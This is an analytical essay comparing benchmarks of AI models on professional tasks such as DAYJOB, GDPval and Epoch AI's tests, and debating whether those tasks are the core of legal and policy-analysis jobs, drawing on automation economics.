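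The slope may be gentle partly because of how the scenarios are written. Most of a ten-hour office task goes into finding documents, resolving contradictions between them and asking colleagues what they meant. When a scenario supplies every necessary fact in 150 words, the model only has to write the final product. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot represent work with files or repeated exchanges with other people. They make a reasonable case that errors in the workers' time estimates are too small to explain the result, but that doesn't address the work the scenarios leave out.

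Nobody sent these answers to a client or saw what happened next, so an answer with a plausible mistake would probably still get a 7 or an 8. Graders in the consultants experiment similarly liked coherent arguments for the wrong brand. "Usable" in this study means that an experienced worker reading the answer would accept it.

### Longer tasks with a folder of files

Other testers have instead chosen long tasks, many documents and strict marking. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, collected 480 tasks from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which reused the test to compare ways of giving agents tools, lists contract review, valuation in a spreadsheet and reconciling survey results among the tasks, which are spread over 33 simulated workspaces with shared files. Most tasks end in a written answer, and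 the rest in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion on the task's list. In January 2026 the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks on its first attempt, ahead of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses even harder tasks. Professionals built 50 tasks in healthcare and 80 in finance, which they estimated would take a person an average of 13.6 and 16.6 hours respectively. The agent gets a short request like one a colleague would send, and a folder that mixes useful files with irrelevant ones, such as fire-drill records in a nursing patient's chart.

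In one task, the agent must say whether anything should stop the first reports on a client's new investment fund from going out that day. One of the 13 files contains a screenshot of a share price in South African cents. Somebody has entered the number in the accounts as rand, each worth 100 cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. To pass, the agent has to find the error, calculate its size, recommend delaying the reports until somebody corrects it, find two smaller pricing mistakes, and avoid flagging correct prices as wrong. The task has 20 criteria in all, while the typical task has about 50.

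Finley and colleagues ran 30 model configurations, five times per task. These are the results for some of them in September 2026.

| Model | Healthcare tasks passed | Finance tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6% | 21.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
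| Median of all 30 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February, only months before the top models. Models stronger than Opus 5.5 have appeared since, so these figures are probably already too low.

Requiring a model to meet every criterion is very demanding. If a model met each of 48 criteria independently with probability 97.1%, it would meet all of them about a quarter of the time (0.971⁴⁸ = 0.24), close to Opus 5.5's healthcare pass rate of 24.7%. It would also meet at least 90% of the criteria in almost every attempt, since it would miss only one or two on average. Opus 5.5 reached 90% in only 62.4% of its healthcare attempts and 58.3% of its finance attempts, so more than a third of its attempts went wrong in many places at once. Either some tasks are far harder than others, or one early mistake, such as the price in the wrong unit, spoils everything that depends on it. Finley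 and colleagues' case studies contain examples of the latter, in which agents carried a wrong input through an otherwise consistent analysis.

Lowering the pass mark to 90% also has a problem, because the criteria have equal weight. An agent could find the $25.7 million overstatement but tell the colleague who asked that the reports can go out once somebody confirms the price's unit. That agent might miss only the criterion about when to release the reports. It would then pass with a score of 95%, and the colleague could send out the client reports with the error still in them.

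The judge in DAYJOB is also a model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the winner is another Claude model. In literature reviews, model judges have favored writing by other models. The DAYJOB judge has to open the files, recompute the numbers and give evidence for each criterion it marks as met, which leaves less room for such a preference. A slight bias could explain the small gap between the two leaders in finance, but the gap in healthcare is 13 points.

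The lowest scores come from the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. Finley and colleagues report that in its first result, from 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. In the same year, graders rated almost half of Claude Opus 4.1's products in GDPval as equal to an expert's.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, and the models failed every attempt (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version that Epoch then built, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models got about the same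 background information as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task with no help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how well models' work products met a list of what Epoch expects from its employees. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the items. An employee who handed in any of these products would have had to revise it. The paper warns against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items. Before publishing, Hong and colleagues removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try and Epoch now partly automates it.

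*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar main result from a new round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

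Eleven tasks at one small organisation are weak evidence about the economy. But Epoch's staff know the work and what they would accept from each other, so a pass from them would mean more than a pass from a stranger paid per rating. Fable's score rose from 65% to 82% between two versions released weeks apart, which is notable if the tasks and marking stayed the same.

### Data analysis

The models Epoch tested did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis tasks than on open-ended work. Their errors, together with those in the finance tasks, show which parts of an analysis models still get wrong.

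An analyst has to choose the data, calculate, interpret the result and present it. Calculation is now the step models do most reliably, because they can run code. In the work products GDPval evaluated in 2025, every model sometimes miscalculated or invented data, but those models were weaker than current ones.

Choosing the data is harder. One DAYJOB folder contains a bank memo giving a borrowing rate of 3.25% and a screenshot of a later chat message in which the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%. On a $10 million loan, the difference is $200,000 a year in interest. A spreadsheet that used the first rate would be wrong even if its arithmetic were correct. Careful arithmetic on the accounts wouldn't expose the unit error in the fund task either. The agent has to open the image and notice that the unit is "ZAr", not "ZAR".

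A model can mistake a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before giving any answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person might have made the same setup mistake, but many would have wondered why so many runs returned nothing.

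Models have mixed results on presentation. Fable 5.1 could make a routine chart. When it was given plenty of examples and asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the graph no longer communicated anything, while the human designer drew a simple one. Liu and colleagues' raters also found that people were better than models at selecting content for summaries.

The housing analyst can therefore trust a model with more of the middle of the work than of the beginning or end. If the analyst has already decided which rent series to use and which years to compare, a current model will probably produce correct tables faster than a colleague would. An analyst who sends it a folder and asks what has happened to rents should first check which files it used.

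### Why the tests disagree

The table puts the designs side by side.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | About 150 words, no files | A worker thinks a manager would use it without edits | 60.0%, average of 41 models up to August 2025 |
| GDPval | 337 words on average, usually one file or none | An expert rates it as good as or better than another expert's work | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1, best of seven models at launch in 2025 |
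| APEX-Agents | A request and a simulated workspace | Meets every criterion | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 |
| DAYJOB | 49 to 81 words on average, 20 to 26 files | Meets every criterion | 24.7% and 23.9%, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A real freelance project | Completes the project | 2.5%, best agent, 2025 |
| Epoch AI | What a new employee would get | Meets every item of an employee standard | No task, six models, November 2026 |

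The last two columns matter most, because the same model's score on the same tasks changes by a factor of two or more when the standard changes. GPT-5 scores 39% in GDPval, but about 82% if a product only has to be usable. Opus 5.5 scores 24.7%, but 62.4% if it may miss a tenth of the criteria. In the MIT study, the share falls from 60% to 27% when the answer has to be better than an average worker's. A score for "professional work" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had to beat a person, match one, satisfy a manager or make no mistakes.

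The amount of detail in the request also has a large effect on the results, and GDPval tested this directly. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Someone who writes a full page explaining what the importer needs, which clause matters and which files to read has done part of the lawyer's work. In DAYJOB, the request sometimes contains a false premise. Before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a harmless weakness of the face, a clinician asks the agent to check some blood tests. The chart mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could mean a torn artery, and the agent has to insist on ruling that out before the patient goes home. Finley and colleagues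 found that agents often accept premises like this one.

The effects of task length and the number of files are harder to separate from other factors, since long tasks usually come with more files and vaguer instructions. Win rates in GDPval were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily for longer ones, while the MIT study found hardly any decline. The MIT tasks have no files, which fits the idea that models have trouble with the source material rather than the writing. Tools also mattered, at least in 2025. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, 35.7% of the failures in the Remote Labor Index were incomplete or malformed products, and 45.6% fell below a professional standard.

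The choice of tasks also affects how high the scores are. A tester who wants a benchmark to stay useful for a year leaves out whatever models already do well, as Epoch did with the chart. Mercor and Surge AI, the companies behind APEX-Agents and DAYJOB, sell expert-made training data to AI developers and have some interest in showing that models still need it. OpenAI has the opposite interest, although it published a result in which a competitor came first. None of this makes the scores wrong, but a low score on a test designed to be hard does not mean that models fail at most of the ordinary work in that field.

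Even the ranking of models depends on the tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. In the same month, Epoch placed it 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. They instead chose fields in which they expect the best models to make the most difference, leaving out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it makes GDPx a poor guide to work such as the housing analyst's.

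### Whether summary-like tasks score higher

If models are best at summarising, merging opinions and giving the typical answer, they should score higher on tasks of that kind than on others within each test. This can only be checked indirectly, because the published results are grouped in other ways. Patwardhan and colleagues break down the GDPval results by sector, occupation, file type and length, Mertens and colleagues break theirs down by group of occupations, and Epoch does so by area of work.

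The MIT study gives the most detail. The shares below are for answers that were usable without edits.

| Group of occupations | Usable answers |
|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

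Legal tasks came last, although lawyers read, summarise and write for much of the day. Repair work came first, probably because the study included only repair tasks that involve text, such as writing up what somebody fixed, and these are simple. The legal figure rests on 600 ratings, but each rater scored five answers to the same scenario, so there were only about 120 separate sets of ratings, and the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. Even so, models seem to do best on tasks that need only a short, ordinary document, rather than in work that consists mostly of documents.

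GDPval weakly supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain-text products, and Claude did better on every other type, but all the models had low win rates on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides and spreadsheets, so file type is a poor proxy for the kind of thinking involved. The strongest models came close to the experts in government work, but also in retail and wholesale trade.

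In Epoch's results, models scored higher on coding and well-defined data analysis, neither of which is summarising, than on research reports. In the reports, they had trouble picking out the key findings, which is the purpose of a summary.

A clear definition of the task therefore seems to predict a model's score better than its resemblance to summarising does. This also explains why models can do well on summaries in one test and badly in another. One DAYJOB request is a single sentence asking for a short document about a case for the hospital's next morbidity and mortality meeting, where doctors review cases that ended badly. Although this resembles a request to summarise the patient's chart, the writer has to work out from the files what went wrong and which entries the doctors need to see. Using the same chart to make a one-page list of the patient's drugs and the dates on which the doses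 changed would be a much easier task.

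## Whether these tasks are the core of high-skill jobs

A model that can reliably list a patient's drugs, but cannot yet work out what the doctors need to discuss, does part of a clinician's work. People who believe such tasks are the core of high-skill jobs consider the rest a minor part of the work, while their critics consider it the reason to employ a clinician. Both sides can accept the same test scores, so they disagree mostly about what the jobs consist of.

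### The case that they are

The argument that these tasks are the core of high-skill jobs starts with how professionals spend the day. The importer's lawyer spends most of it reading, and much of the rest writing down what they learned. A dispute over late furniture rarely raises a new point of law, so the lawyer mostly finds what courts have already decided and restates it for the client. On this view, the rest of the job is presentation, such as the tone of the memo and a reassuring manner on the phone, so a model that reads and restates well can do the part that takes a law degree.

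Law is the usual example. Curl notes in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that researchers consider legal services especially vulnerable to disruption by AI. Fox says that language models, much like many lawyers, work through huge quantities of text and find "convincing-sounding things to say about them". Fox does not say that this work is the core of a lawyer's job, and immediately goes on to mention lawyers who have embarrassed themselves by filing arguments with invented cases.

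Arad, a practising lawyer, goes further in *Copycat law*, writing that "99% of lawyers are copycat lawyers" who follow the 1% with original ideas, and that AI is also a follower by nature. The 99% figure is rhetorical and has no data behind it. If it were roughly right, the strong claim would hold for nearly the whole profession. Arad draws the opposite conclusion, comparing AI to a musician who covers other people's songs and rarely matches the originals. But Arad overlooks Cunningham's point that averaging over thousands of lawyers cancels many of their individual mistakes.

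The economist Daniel Susskind rejects the usual argument that professionals are safe from automation because their work needs creativity, judgement and empathy. He called it a fallacy in a 2025 conference talk covered by UNLEASH's *There are going to be lots of jobs for people to do* (2025). Chess grandmasters, for example, rely on judgement built up over decades, and programs beat them by other means. The chess example doesn't show whether a program can do any particular professional task.

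### Suleyman's forecast

The best-known statement on this side is Mustafa Suleyman's February 2026 forecast that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, which means by some point between February and August 2027. Suleyman was talking about tasks, but Fortune (2026) presented this as a forecast about people, writing that law and business graduates had 18 months before they were out of luck.

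In June Suleyman said he had meant that AI would help these workers complete tasks. According to The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work*, his examples were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. Automating these "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all". Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* presented this as a retraction, and *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) described him as the latest of several AI leaders to back away from such forecasts.

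The two statements are compatible, since most tasks could disappear while the role stays, but the emphasis changed a great deal. The February statement covered most of what a lawyer does at a computer, whereas emails and slides are work that critics had always called peripheral. In December he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*. Exceeding people is harder than matching them, so the later date does not necessarily mean he had lowered his expectations.

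Whether the February forecast comes true depends on what "fully automated" means. The forecast could still prove right, at least for short written work, if the term means that a model could do most tasks when given all the facts. But it will almost certainly fail if the term means that people will have stopped doing them, since workers were spending only about 5% of their hours using generative AI in August 2026. A guest on a Lawfare podcast described four stages between an AI advance and its effect on a profession: better models, products built on them, workers who learn to use the products, and changes to laws, norms and business models. The guest considered the last stage the hardest, and 18 months is very little time for it. Suleyman also has an interest in a short deadline because Microsoft sells AI tools to offices.

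### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction, which is using the information you have to estimate information you lack, and judgement, which is working out how much each possible outcome is worth. On their account, judgement is the part that might be left for people. AI lowers the cost of prediction, and they argue that this can make judgement more valuable, because a forecast helps only people who know what they want.

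Suppose the seller offers the importer $60,000 to settle. Going to court costs $15,000, and brings in $100,000 if the importer wins and nothing if it loses. Let p be the chance of winning, and L the harm that a defeat would do to the business beyond the legal costs. Going to court is better if

100,000p − 15,000 − (1 − p)L > 60,000.

A model that has read thousands of rulings may estimate p better than the lawyer does. If p is 0.8 and L is zero, going to court is worth $65,000 on average, and the importer should refuse the offer. But if a defeat would lead the bank to call in a loan, L could be large, and the importer should settle if it is above $25,000. A better forecast that raises p to 0.85 would raise that threshold to about $67,000, but the importer would still need to know L to decide.

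In Mind Matters' *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients*, the economist Gary Smith answers Suleyman with a similar case. A prosecutor offers a defendant a deal. The defence lawyer considers the evidence, the jury, the prosecutor's competence and how the client would come across as a witness, then tells the client what could happen and how likely each outcome is. Smith says no amount of training could prepare a model to do this reliably.

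Smith's example is mostly prediction, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect machines to take over. The judgement, such as how many years in prison the defendant would accept to avoid the risk of more, is already the client's to make. Smith's point about information is stronger. A lawyer who has spent ten hours with the client has some idea of how the client will hold up under cross-examination, which no document records. A model may therefore lack the necessary facts, but this does not support the claim that models could never reason well with them. Smith cites no tests, and the centre that publishes Mind Matters is openly committed to human exceptionalism.

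A model could eventually exercise judgement too. The importer can type in the size of the loan, and a model can ask about it, but the importer may not realise the loan matters until somebody asks.

### Deciding which question to ask

Clients often ask the wrong question. The importer wants to know whether to settle, but a good lawyer may first ask whether the importer's insurer has to agree to any settlement, and nothing in the thirty court decisions would prompt that question. Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* reports a similar argument from Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box. He calls judgement, context and the messy parts the last mile of human work, and doesn't expect AI to automate them soon.

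Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* that three economists argue in a book that the jobs most likely to survive AI are the messiest, which aren't necessarily the hardest. This fits the results from tests of complete work products. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers removed hints about where to look and how to approach the task, and agents often accepted a false premise in a colleague's request. Difficult calculations with clear inputs caused less trouble.

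Defenders of the strong claim can reply that most of the questions a lawyer asks are typical. For example, practitioners' guides tell lawyers to check the client's insurance, so a model trained on those guides can learn to ask about it. This reply is right for ordinary cases. The lawyer's advantage is in noticing when a case is unusual. Unusual cases are less common, but recognizing them may be most of what an experienced lawyer adds.

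### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People used to cite Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell to explain why computers could not do professional work. The remark now supports the narrower argument that models lack knowledge that leaves no traces in text. For example, the importer's lawyer may know that the seller's lawyer always bluffs until the week before a hearing, or that a certain judge loses patience with long expert reports. Models can still learn a skill that nobody can put into words if it leaves traces in text, as legal writing does.

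Employers are trying to get more of this knowledge into text. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI harvest the information, and the prospect of systems that listen to every meeting and office chat. If this works, models will gain much of what only long-serving staff know. But people will probably be careful what they say about a judge when they are being recorded, and a recording of a negotiation doesn't include the offer a lawyer considered but didn't make.

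A law firm also has written knowledge that is private. Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work*, an opinion article, predicts that this know-how will matter most once models become commodities. A junior lawyer with access to the firm's records of deal terms and litigation strategies can draw on what the whole firm has learned, which no client can match. This is a good argument that a firm with a model will outperform a client with a model, but it is weaker evidence of the individual lawyer's value, because the files stay with the firm when the lawyer leaves.

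### Persuading and coordinating people

Smith thinks that the real work of good lawyers is making persuasive arguments and negotiating acceptable agreements, while searching for precedents is routine. For office work in general, a Norwegian study (abstract on The Living Library) gives some evidence of how much time goes into dealing with colleagues. It found that meetings take up 12% of work hours and 14% of firms' wage bills. An hour in a meeting costs about a fifth more in wages than other hours, presumably because better-paid people attend more meetings. Most meeting time goes into planning, solving problems, sharing information and coordinating projects.

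The study also found that firms with high pay and high revenue hold more meetings, even though their employees' time is more expensive, and that workers' wages grow faster where meetings are more frequent. These are correlations, and successful firms may have more to coordinate. Since workers spend 88% of their hours outside meetings, coordination can be the core of office work only if an hour of it is worth far more than an hour of other work.

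A caption in The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that faster output from AI could create more need for coordination and decisions. On The Lawfare Podcast, Curl says that if both sides in a legal dispute use AI, each can examine a hundred times as many cases, and the amount of work may simply go up. The value of a lawyer's memo then depends on how much better it is than the other side's, and a good model gives neither side an advantage when both have one.

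Models can also do some of the persuading. Groups in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred the machine's compromise statements to those of trained amateur mediators 56% of the time. The experiments did not test the different skill of keeping an angry supplier on the phone.

### Answering for the result

The importer is also paying for someone to answer for the advice. A lawyer who gives negligent advice may have to pay damages or lose the right to practise, and a model cannot do either. Smith cites a list of nearly 1,000 cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The lawyers and litigants who filed that material had to explain themselves.

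This argument is hard to refute, but it concerns legal responsibility, which a model would not gain however well it read or wrote. It therefore does not show that the lawyer does the difficult thinking, since a lawyer who signs every memo unread is also responsible for the result. Signing responsibly requires checking the memo, which can take a lawyer new to the field almost as long as writing it.

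The law professor David Yosifon is more optimistic, Santa Clara University reports, and expects AI to support lawyers as earlier technologies did. The printing press let the public read the law, but people still needed lawyers to interpret it and argue in court. The comparison is weak on the disputed point, because a model, unlike a printed statute, can at least propose an interpretation.

### Whether forecasters underrate other people's jobs

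The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor calls Suleyman's forecast "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful" in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (The Straits Times, 2026). She argues that such predictions show how little forecasters understand what other people's jobs involve. She told Info-Tech Research Group in an interview that the public had become an audience for very big predictions, mostly from the leaders of technology companies.

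GOLIKEHELLMACHINE's *Who is Work For?* (2026), a personal blog post, makes the charge more bluntly. Its writer, who has spent over two decades in training and operations, thinks that AI researchers barely notice work that machines can't do and have no respect for it. The post's most vivid example is breaking up a mass of fat in a sewer with a pickaxe. The complaint is fair when applied to forecasts for the whole economy, but it has little bearing on lawyers and policy analysts.

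Some evidence supports O'Connor. Most of the people who rated tasks for the best-known exposure scores had no experience of the jobs. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, the most experienced people gave lower estimates than beginners of the share of their own tasks that AI could do. But professionals, especially experienced ones, have reasons to overrate their own work, including pride and income.

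Another explanation is that forecasters generalise from the job they know best. The Decoder reports that Suleyman thinks the shift has already begun and gives software as his example. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, but nobody can test a legal opinion or a housing policy that way. A forecaster could therefore be right about software engineering and still be too optimistic about law.

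### The analyst of a public consultation

The housing analyst's consultation is a useful test because the Department for Transport has published figures on the cost of this kind of work. The department runs about 55 consultations a year. Turning free-text comments into counts of themes typically takes more than half of a consultation's budget, and can take months. The work consists of sorting and condensing what people have already said, so the strong claim should fit this case well.

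CAT, the department's tool, takes over most of the manual sorting. The department estimates that this saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it defines as about 15,000 responses and a million words. Such a consultation costs £80,000 to £100,000, so the estimated saving is £40,000 to £70,000. The remaining £24,000 to £50,000 pays for designing the survey, reviewing themes, managing the project, synthesising the results and writing the report.

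Over its first four consultations, CAT analysed 200,000 responses and saved an estimated £500,000 and 15,000 hours. That is four and a half minutes per response, or 1,125 hours for a medium-sized consultation. Officials take one to five hours per question to review the list of themes, so a ten-question consultation needs at most 50 hours of review, less than 5% of the time sorting by hand would have taken.

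These are rough estimates by the team that built the tool. They assume that people would otherwise have analysed every response carefully, but officials sometimes read only a sample when a consultation is very large. The saving would be smaller in those cases, though officials would also gain an analysis of all the responses. Even half the estimated saving would be a big change.

CAT labelled responses accurately enough that the department made checking the labels optional. The department advises that staff spend their time reviewing the themes and synthesising the results to shape policy, which includes reading responses to choose quotations that represent the main views.

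The review is short but requires judgment. Most of the 15 users surveyed called it easy, but they often wanted to discuss a theme with a colleague, which could take a long time. Some could not decide whether to have one theme for accessible travel or a separate theme for each mode of transport. That choice depends on whether the department is considering one policy for all transport or different policies for buses and trains, which the responses don't show.

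The budget figure doesn't settle whether sorting responses is the core of an analyst's job. A defender of the strong claim can argue that a model now does most of the work and that much of the rest, such as project management, is overhead, while a critic can argue that sorting was always preparation for the advice to ministers. The figure is inconclusive partly because it describes a consultation's budget, and the analyst may not be the one who sorts the responses. In the department's own tests, paid crowd workers did nearly all of the human labelling. A ministry might likewise hire a contractor whose main job is sorting responses, while its own analyst approves the themes and writes the advice.

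### Three meanings of "core"

The two sides also mean different things by "core". It can mean the tasks that take the most time, the tasks that need the scarcest skill, or the tasks where a mistake does the most damage.

| Meaning | Consultation | Importer's dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the most time | Sorting responses | Reading and drafting |
| Needs the scarcest skill | Choosing themes that fit the decisions ahead, turning results into policy | Judging how this opponent, judge and client will behave |
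| Mistakes do the most damage | Wording the questions, leaving out a theme, the final advice | The recommendation, an overlooked ruling, a missed court deadline |

Measured by time, the strong claim is right about the consultation and probably about the lawyer. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, written before chatbots existed, Remus and Levy measured how lawyers at large firms spent their time. They concluded that automation would measurably reduce demand for that time, but by less than popular accounts suggested. Time is a poor guide to what clients value, though. A surgeon may spend more hours on paperwork and appointments than in the operating theatre. The time a task takes also changes once a machine takes it over. Sorting, for example, takes little of anyone's time once CAT does it.

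Scarcity is the standard closest to what clients and employers pay a particular profession for. By this standard, the strong claim fits the consultation poorly. Crowd workers could already sort responses, though somewhat less consistently than trained researchers, while few people know both the responses and the decisions a minister can actually take. The claim fits law better. Finding the relevant rulings and writing a sound account of them takes years of training, so few people could do this work until models recently took over a good part of it.

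Defining the core by scarcity can also make the strong claim impossible to prove. *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) examines a 2015 American appeals court ruling that illustrates the problem. A lawyer hired to review documents under close instructions sued for overtime pay, which employers need not give to people who are practising law. The court let the case continue, reasoning that somebody who does only what a machine could do entirely is not practising law. On that definition, each task that a machine can do entirely stops counting as legal practice, so the core can never be automated, however little of it remains. A fair test has to use the skills that were scarce before the models arrived.

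Judging which tasks are core by the consequences of mistakes gives a different answer again. One wrong label among 15,000 responses changes a theme's share by 0.007 percentage points. If the tool randomly misses a tenth of the mentions of a theme that 30% of people raised, the report will show 27%, and the advice will probably be the same. If the theme is missing from the list, the report will omit it entirely. A badly worded question is worse, because no later step can repair the answers. British courts can also overturn a decision if a minister did not properly consider the responses.

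Sorting errors can still distort the results, however. Officials found that in some cases CAT had misclassified whether a response was positive or negative. If it did this consistently with a phrase that 5% of respondents used, it would move them all to the wrong side and change the gap between the two sides by ten percentage points. Errors therefore do more damage when they follow a pattern, and optional checking makes a pattern harder to notice.

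A task can have high stakes without requiring scarce skill. A lawyer who misses a court deadline can lose the whole claim, but a calendar can keep track of deadlines. Critics of the view that the tasks language models do well are the core of high-skill jobs often treat the tasks that need judgement as the same ones where mistakes have the worst consequences, but the two groups only partly overlap.

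### Whether models are learning the rest

The strong claim would be more convincing if models could also do the remaining work, and they are improving at some of it. Choosing the categories is a kind of framing, and CAT already drafts them. Using 2025 models and no human help, it found 75% of the themes that people had listed. The Scottish officials who edited Consult's themes thought afterwards that they should have trusted its first list more. In ordinary consultations, models may already be able to replace much of this judgement.

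Models are improving quickly on longer work, from a low starting point. In DAYJOB's September results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, passed none of the tasks, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed about a quarter. Between October and November, the best average score on Epoch AI's own work rose from 65% to 82%. These gains include better calculation, presentation and judgement, and nobody can tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

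The more direct evidence on judgement is less favourable. In Epoch's research tasks, the November models still had trouble identifying the key findings. In the comparison of literature reviews, GPT-5.2 supported its claims almost as well as people did but was much worse than them at structure and suggestions for further research, though that model is about a year old. The AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a much greater intellectual achievement than any of these tasks, but mathematicians had stated the problem precisely long before the agents started.

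As of December 2026, the strong claim is true of many professional jobs if "core" means the tasks that take the most time. If it means the tasks that need the scarcest skills, the claim is true of some of the lawyer's work and little of the analyst's. This second answer could change quickly, because models' scores are rising and no argument shows that models cannot learn judgement or framing.

Responsibility is different, because people may want to keep a decision however capable models become. On the same Lawfare podcast, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that judges often make law. He would want people to keep judging what the world should look like even if machines could do all other work. His argument is about who ought to decide, so a model that wrote better rulings than any judge would not refute it. It also applies to a minister deciding on rent control, though less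 obviously to the analyst who drafts the advice.

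## What happens to a job when some of its tasks are automated

Suppose a language model takes over the reading and drafting in the importer's dispute, and the lawyer keeps the advice, the phone calls and the responsibility. The lawyer might then earn more, earn less or lose the job. Drafting was the core of the job, but the outcome also depends on the tasks that are left. Economists have recently proposed three models of what happens next, each based on a different factor: how difficult the remaining tasks are, how much they depend on the automated ones, and whether an employer can separate the two kinds of task.

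### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why computers affected accounting clerks and inventory clerks in opposite ways. Accounting clerks no longer had to record transactions or reconcile bank statements, and were left mostly with problems that take training to solve. Inventory clerks no longer had to compute prices or check stock against specifications, and were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

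| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The model behind this explanation has two main assumptions. The first is that tasks and workers can be ranked on one scale of expertise, and a worker can do any task at or below their own level. The second is that everyone in an occupation must do all of its tasks that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

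Suppose a job has four equally long tasks, rated 20, 40, 60 and 80 for difficulty, where a rating of 80 means that only the most expert 20% of workers can do the task.

| | Average difficulty | Hardest task | Workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 80 | 20% |
| A machine takes the hardest task | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| A machine takes the easiest task | 60 | 80 | 20% |

Automating the hardest task in a job lets twice as many people do the job, so employment rises and competition pushes pay down. If the easiest task is automated instead, each worker spends the whole day on work that few people can do, and pay rises.

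Autor and Thompson also say that employment falls in the second case because fewer people qualify. The example doesn't show this, since the hardest task was already keeping the other 80% out. MIT lecture slides (2026) on an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks give a more cautious prediction, that employment stays level or falls when the lost tasks are the easy ones. It could fall because workers who are slow at the hard tasks can no longer make up for it on the easy ones. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason in the case of the accounting clerks, that the remaining clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

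They tested the model on 303 American occupations. To avoid judging each task themselves, they counted a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a particular field. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Relative to others, occupations that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain workers, while those that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose workers. The number of tasks had a separate effect, since occupations that lost tasks of any kind tended to shrink.

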